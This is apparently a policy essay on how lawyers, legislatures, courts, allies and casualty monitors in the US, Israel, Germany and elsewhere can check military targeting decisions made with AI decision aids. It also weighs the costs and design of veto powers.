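A president is entitled to advisers he trusts, and a commander, not a lawyer, decides whether to strike. But Hegseth gave no public example of bad advice from the military lawyers he removed, so others could reasonably conclude that he objected to lawyers who refuse.

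Since 2004, federal law has forbidden anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with military lawyers' ability to give independent legal advice. The law doesn't protect their jobs or require anyone to follow their advice. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had warned in August that planned strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs could be unlawful killings. More senior officials overruled the lawyer, and the strikes began on 2 September.

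The lawyer could therefore object to the strikes but not stop them. The objection may still matter, because an official who went ahead after a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance before a court or congressional committee. The dispute over the boat strikes was not about a decision aid, and no comparable dispute about an aid's output has become public.

### Israel's military legal branch

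Israel's military lawyers are formally more independent. Their head, the military advocate general, takes professional guidance from the civilian attorney general, not the chief of staff, and the army says its lawyers' legal opinions bind commanders. The branch also decides whether to prosecute soldiers, so it may later investigate a strike it advised on.

The Israeli military's legal branch kept its legal status and its staff after 7 October 2023, but there is little sign that it restrained the bombing. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time, said that legal advice never restricted him. In November 2025 Reuters reported that American intelligence had learned in 2024 that Israeli military lawyers saw evidence that could support war crimes charges. If that report is correct, the lawyers recognised a problem and were unable or unwilling to stop it.

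Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, examined 52 investigations that the army reportedly opened between October 2023 and June 2025. It found that 88 per cent had been closed without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome. The figure shows that few officers had seen a colleague punished. It doesn't measure how many cases deserved prosecution, because some investigations will always be unfinished during a war.

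When the branch did act, it ran into populist pressure. In July 2024 military police went to the Sde Teiman detention base to question reservists suspected of abusing a Palestinian prisoner. A crowd that included members of the governing coalition broke into the base in protest. The military advocate general, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, continued the case despite strong public pressure, and prosecutors charged five reservists in February 2025.

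The case also ended Tomer-Yerushalmi's career. In October 2025 she resigned and admitted approving the leak of a video of the alleged abuse. She said she did it to counter false propaganda against military law enforcement. Police arrested her a few days later. Ministers had attacked the prosecution for months, but the leak, a serious offence if the allegations were true, gave them a much stronger argument. Political pressure alone therefore doesn't explain her departure.

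The branch brought a politically damaging case about one prisoner, but nobody outside the army can identify an air strike that it stopped. One reason may be that prosecutors can work on a prisoner's case for months, while a lawyer reviewing a target has to rely on a file prepared by intelligence officers. If the file omits that Lavender chose the man at a lower threshold, even a lawyer willing to object has no reason to ask about it.

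### German contracts above 25 million euros

Since 1981 the German defence ministry has needed the approval of parliament's budget committee for large contracts, now defined as those above 25 million euros. The ministry sends the committee a paper on each contract before signing it, and members can ask questions, demand changes or refuse approval.

The committee used this power in June 2017, when its Social Democrats held up the lease of the Heron TP drone for a year, although their party was in the government. The committee did not depend on the ministry for its budget or its members' jobs, and it could block the contract by doing nothing.

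The committee's power may be weaker when it decides quickly. On 17 December 2025 it approved 30 military purchases worth about 50 billion euros in a single session. Members had received the papers beforehand, and most of the purchases may have been sensible, but 30 approvals in a day leave little time to debate each one, just as a long target list leaves little time to check each name.

Price is also a poor guide to the danger of a decision aid. A warehouse for spare parts can cost more than 25 million euros, while a trial licence for targeting software may cost much less. A ministry could start with a cheap trial, connect the software to its other systems, and ask parliament for approval only once removing it would be expensive. Nothing suggests that the German ministry plans this, but the 25 million euro limit would allow it.

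The rule has not yet been tested on a large purchase of AI command software, but the committee will probably have to decide on one within two years. It could make payment depend on a published error rate, or on a record of who changes the threshold. It could also approve the contract after asking only whether the supplier is European.

### Congress and the defence bill for 2027

Congress has more power over the American military than any office in the Pentagon does, because it controls the military's funding and can turn policy into law. Its main instrument is the defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year since 1961.

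Earlier acts mostly gave Congress the right to be informed. Under the act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. People outside the Pentagon learn much less about the waiver board. But the rule applies only to autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could waive a test of a targeting aid without sending a notice.

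The 2026 act also requires an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The assessment would cover a chatbot that helps thousands of people write emails but not an aid that 200 officers use to choose targets.

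The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote stricter rules into its draft for 2027. It finished the draft on 10 June 2026 and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Much of the AI text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would:

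- require systems to let people supervise them, intervene, and take manual control if something fails
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for testing
- create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

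The records and the register would matter most for decision aids. An investigator could use the records to learn why software proposed a target. The register of near misses would include wrong targets that someone caught in time, which a count of civilian deaths leaves out. It is less clear how much of the draft would bind an aid such as Maven. The draft refers to human responsibility for "the use of force", and the Pentagon could argue that software which only recommends a target does not use force.

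The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it gave much of the checking to the test office whose budget the administration wants to cut. A legal duty to test will achieve little if nobody has time to do the testing. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's work but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

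The House draft is less demanding than the Senate's and lacks its detailed rules on records and human control. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and requires procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The list of sections published by the House Armed Services Committee also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, which Hegseth's critics want, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly, which his supporters want.

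### How a dispute over Iran held up the AI rules

These provisions stalled because they were part of a much larger bill, not because either party killed them. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war on Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on its Armed Services Committee, said that supporting any defence measure meant supporting "this war with no end in sight" (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

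House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes. The rules on targeting software records therefore depended partly on the dispute over voter identification.

Public pressure led Democrats who wanted tighter control of the military to delay a bill that would have provided it, because voting for the bill would have looked like support for the war. They may still have been right to delay it, since a vote on a trillion-dollar budget is one of the few strong means Congress has to object to a war, and the AI rules could return in another bill.

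In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still had to compare the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. According to Kweller (2026), in *US-Israel defense and intelligence provisions likely to be dropped from Pentagon bill*, the two chambers were negotiating a compromise by early December but had not published its text. Nobody outside the talks could tell which AI provisions would survive. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), published in October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged Congress to keep strong AI provisions.

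### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Republicans have until then to finish the bill on their own terms, as the Washington Examiner's *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (2026) points out. If they fail, the bill expires and the new Congress has to start again, with Reed and Coons's party running the committees.

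Control of the committees matters more for decision aids than a few extra votes, because a chair can call hearings, subpoena documents and decide what goes into the first draft of the next bill. The unpublished report on Minab is an obvious one to demand. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that on 16 September witnesses told members of the outgoing Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) have since proposed, in *Questions for Congress*, what members should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

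The new majority will also control spending. The likely new chair of the House committee has talked of capping the defence budget at $1 trillion, according to Defense One's *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026). A cap would give Congress leverage, but it could also harm the safeguards, because the Pentagon may protect its weapons programmes and spend less on testers when money is short. To prevent that, Congress would have to reserve money for the test office and the civilian harm programme.

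Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He can also sign a law and leave the Pentagon to carry it out slowly, as it has with parts of the 2026 act. Relations between lawmakers and the Pentagon were poor even under a Republican Congress. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustrations between them.

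By the three tests, Congress exists, has its own staff and has changed some things, including the legal status of the civilian protection center. But its access is weak, and members were still asking for the Minab findings nine months after the strike. It won't be clear until at least January whether a hostile majority can do better.

### Courts arrive late

Judges don't depend on a defence minister for their jobs, but they can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case. Judge Lin could suspend measures against Anthropic within a month because the company sued over its own losses. It is much harder for the families of people killed in a strike to bring such a case.

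In the United States, it is hard to get a court to rule on whether a military strike was justified. After the embassy bombings in 1998, President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes, which destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American officials had linked to chemical weapons and al-Qaeda. The owner denied the link and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the strike was justified, holding that this was a political question for the president and Congress. An American court would probably respond similarly to a suit over a mistaken strike on a target recommended by a decision aid.

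Dutch judges have gone further. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled compound near Chora in Afghanistan and killed civilians. In 2022, 15 years later, a district court in The Hague ruled the bombing unlawful because the state had not given enough evidence that the compound was a military target at the time. A ministry that cannot produce the data behind a recommendation might therefore lose such a case even if the recommendation was sound.

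In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have well-founded information about a person's identity and activity, consider less harmful means, and investigate independently afterwards. Approving a target named by Lavender after twenty seconds of review would be hard to reconcile with that standard. No known ruling has applied the standard to a decision aid, so it remains untested as a protection. The families most likely to invoke it live in Gaza and have little access to the evidence.

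### Allies can refuse their own part

An ally can refuse to supply aircraft, bases or intelligence for a strike it thinks unlawful or unwise, and ministers in the country planning the strike cannot dismiss the people who refuse. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in US strikes it considered illegal. When the war on Iran began, Spain refused to let American aircraft use the bases at Rota and Morón for it, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain.

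Both governments resisted a much more powerful ally, but the strikes went ahead without them. A refusal stops an attack only if the refusing government supplies something the attacker cannot replace. A refusal could still affect a decision aid, since a government that withdraws its intelligence may leave the software with less data. Losing that data could prevent strikes, or make the remaining recommendations less accurate if commanders carry on.

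During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, members had an agreed right to object to targets. France used it to protect bridges in Belgrade. American commanders complained about the resulting delays and flew some missions, including those by B-2 bombers, under separate national orders. On 7 May, a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and American databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

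Allied officers might not have noticed the error either, since they often relied on American data, as the Dutch did at Hawija. But some allies had diplomats in Belgrade who knew where the embassy was, and the separate orders removed any chance that someone would ask them. A commander who finds a veto too strict may look for a way around it, so a veto works well only if it covers every way to order a strike.

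### Public counts of civilian deaths

Journalists and groups such as Airwars cannot block military decisions, but they have changed policy several times. Reporting on the Kabul strike and the war against Islamic State led to Austin's civilian harm plan, and Dutch reporters forced their government to disclose its role in the Hawija strike. A government also cannot easily shut down an organisation that is based in another country and has its own donors.

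Official counts are easier for a government to stop. In 2016 President Obama ordered annual publication of the number of people killed in strikes outside war zones, including strikes by the CIA. Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. He could not revoke a separate annual report on civilian casualties from military operations, because Congress had required it by law in 2017. A statute protects a public report better than it protects a large staff, because anyone can see when a report is missing, while a center can lose nine-tenths of its staff and still formally exist.

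An outside casualty count cannot show whether software proposed a target, what score the target had, or whether anyone checked it. Airwars identified most of the dead at Minab by name but could not explain why the site was still on an American list. A count can establish that something went wrong, but an official with access then has to find out what it was.

### Budget, blocking power and publicity

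| Institution | Who controls its money | What it can block | What the public can see | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian harm programme | Pentagon, within limits set by Congress | Nothing | Its policy, but little of its work | Exists, with most of its staff gone |
| US test office | Congress, after a Pentagon request | Full production of major weapons | An annual report | Delayed the F-35, then lost half its staff |
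| US military lawyers | The armed services | Nothing, since commanders decide | Very little | Superiors overruled a known objection |
| Israeli military lawyers | The army and defence ministry | Unlawful strikes, on paper | Some prosecutions | Brought a costly case, but no known strike stopped |
| German budget committee | Parliament | Contracts of 25 million euros or more | Its decisions, but few details | Blocked a drone lease, untested on decision aids |
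| US Congress | Congress | Money and legal authority | Votes and most hearings | Saved some legal duties but not the staff |
| Courts | Parliament or Congress | Unlawful acts, if someone can sue | Published rulings | Slow, with little access for victims abroad |
| Allies | Their own governments | Their own aircraft, bases and data | Some refusals | Refused, but the strikes continued |
| Airwars and the press | Donors, readers and owners | Nothing | Almost all of their findings | Prompted reforms, usually years later |

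The institutions that kept their staff mostly get their money from someone other than the defence minister, while the offices that lost people had a minister who could cut them with a memo. Israel's legal branch is an exception, because it kept its staff despite depending on the defence ministry. As far as outsiders know, it had not obstructed the bombing, so there was less reason to cut it.

Institutions with separate budgets are often removed from targeting decisions. A German MP or a Dutch judge can refuse a minister, but neither will see the current target list. The lawyers and civilian harm specialists who do see it work for the people they may have to refuse. This makes it hard to tell whether independence protects an institution or whether politicians leave distant institutions alone because they interfere less.

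A legislature could pay for an independent reviewer in each targeting headquarters, appoint them for a fixed term, and require a written reason whenever a commander overrules them. The promised Dutch authority comes closest in its power to block, because it must approve each strike, but it belongs to the ministry and has not yet operated in a large war.

Publicity seems to help protect an institution when outsiders can act on it, as Congress can on the test office's annual report. A legislature that wants a public record to provide this protection therefore has to decide both what the record contains and who receives it.

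### When a veto costs lives

Commanders reasonably object that a person who can block a strike has a reason to refuse too often. That person will rarely be held responsible for what the enemy does after a blocked strike, but may be held responsible for an approved strike that kills children. Giving several reviewers a veto makes the problem worse. If each of four reviewers independently rejects 10 per cent of sound targets, only about 66 per cent of those targets get through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656), and the rejected ones could include missile crews about to fire.

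Slow approval of equipment can also kill. In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,100 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007, and many soldiers died in weaker ones in the meantime. Officials who doubted the need or had other priorities held up the request. Once Defense Secretary Robert Gates took charge, the Pentagon tested the vehicles while factories were still building them. Removing the independent test office would not have brought them to Iraq any sooner.

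Germany's dispute over armed drones is a better example of a veto that put soldiers at risk. German forces left Afghanistan in 2021 without the armed drones their ministry had wanted since 2012. It is hard to say how many casualties the drones would have prevented, since the Good Friday battle took place before the delay began. The objection is still reasonable, because politicians made soldiers wait for a weapon while arguing about uses that most of those soldiers had never proposed.

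A veto can exempt urgent decisions, so that commanders keep the authority to act at once when troops are under fire or a missile is about to launch, with a review afterwards. A building that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually wait. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets for the first day of a war, and 100 are buildings whose files nobody has checked for years. Holding those 100 back leaves 900 to strike, and the aircraft assigned to them can often take on a different target. Waiting is riskier if one of the buildings is a command post that has to be hit before the enemy disperses, so a named senior officer should be able to release it and sign for the decision.

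A deadline also reduces the harm from delay. If a reviewer has not answered within an hour, the case can go to a higher officer instead of counting as approved. Treating silence as approval would let a headquarters defeat the veto by sending more targets than the reviewers can read. Publishing how often reviewers refuse, and how often later evidence proved them right, would make it easier to tell whether they are too cautious.

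None of the institutions described here publishes such figures for decision aids, so neither critics nor supporters of vetoes can show how many people died or survived because of the refusals. The argument for a veto is strongest when the target will stay where it is, the evidence is old and many civilians may be nearby, as at Minab. It is much weaker when the target is a missile launcher in an empty desert and the launcher will move in ten minutes.
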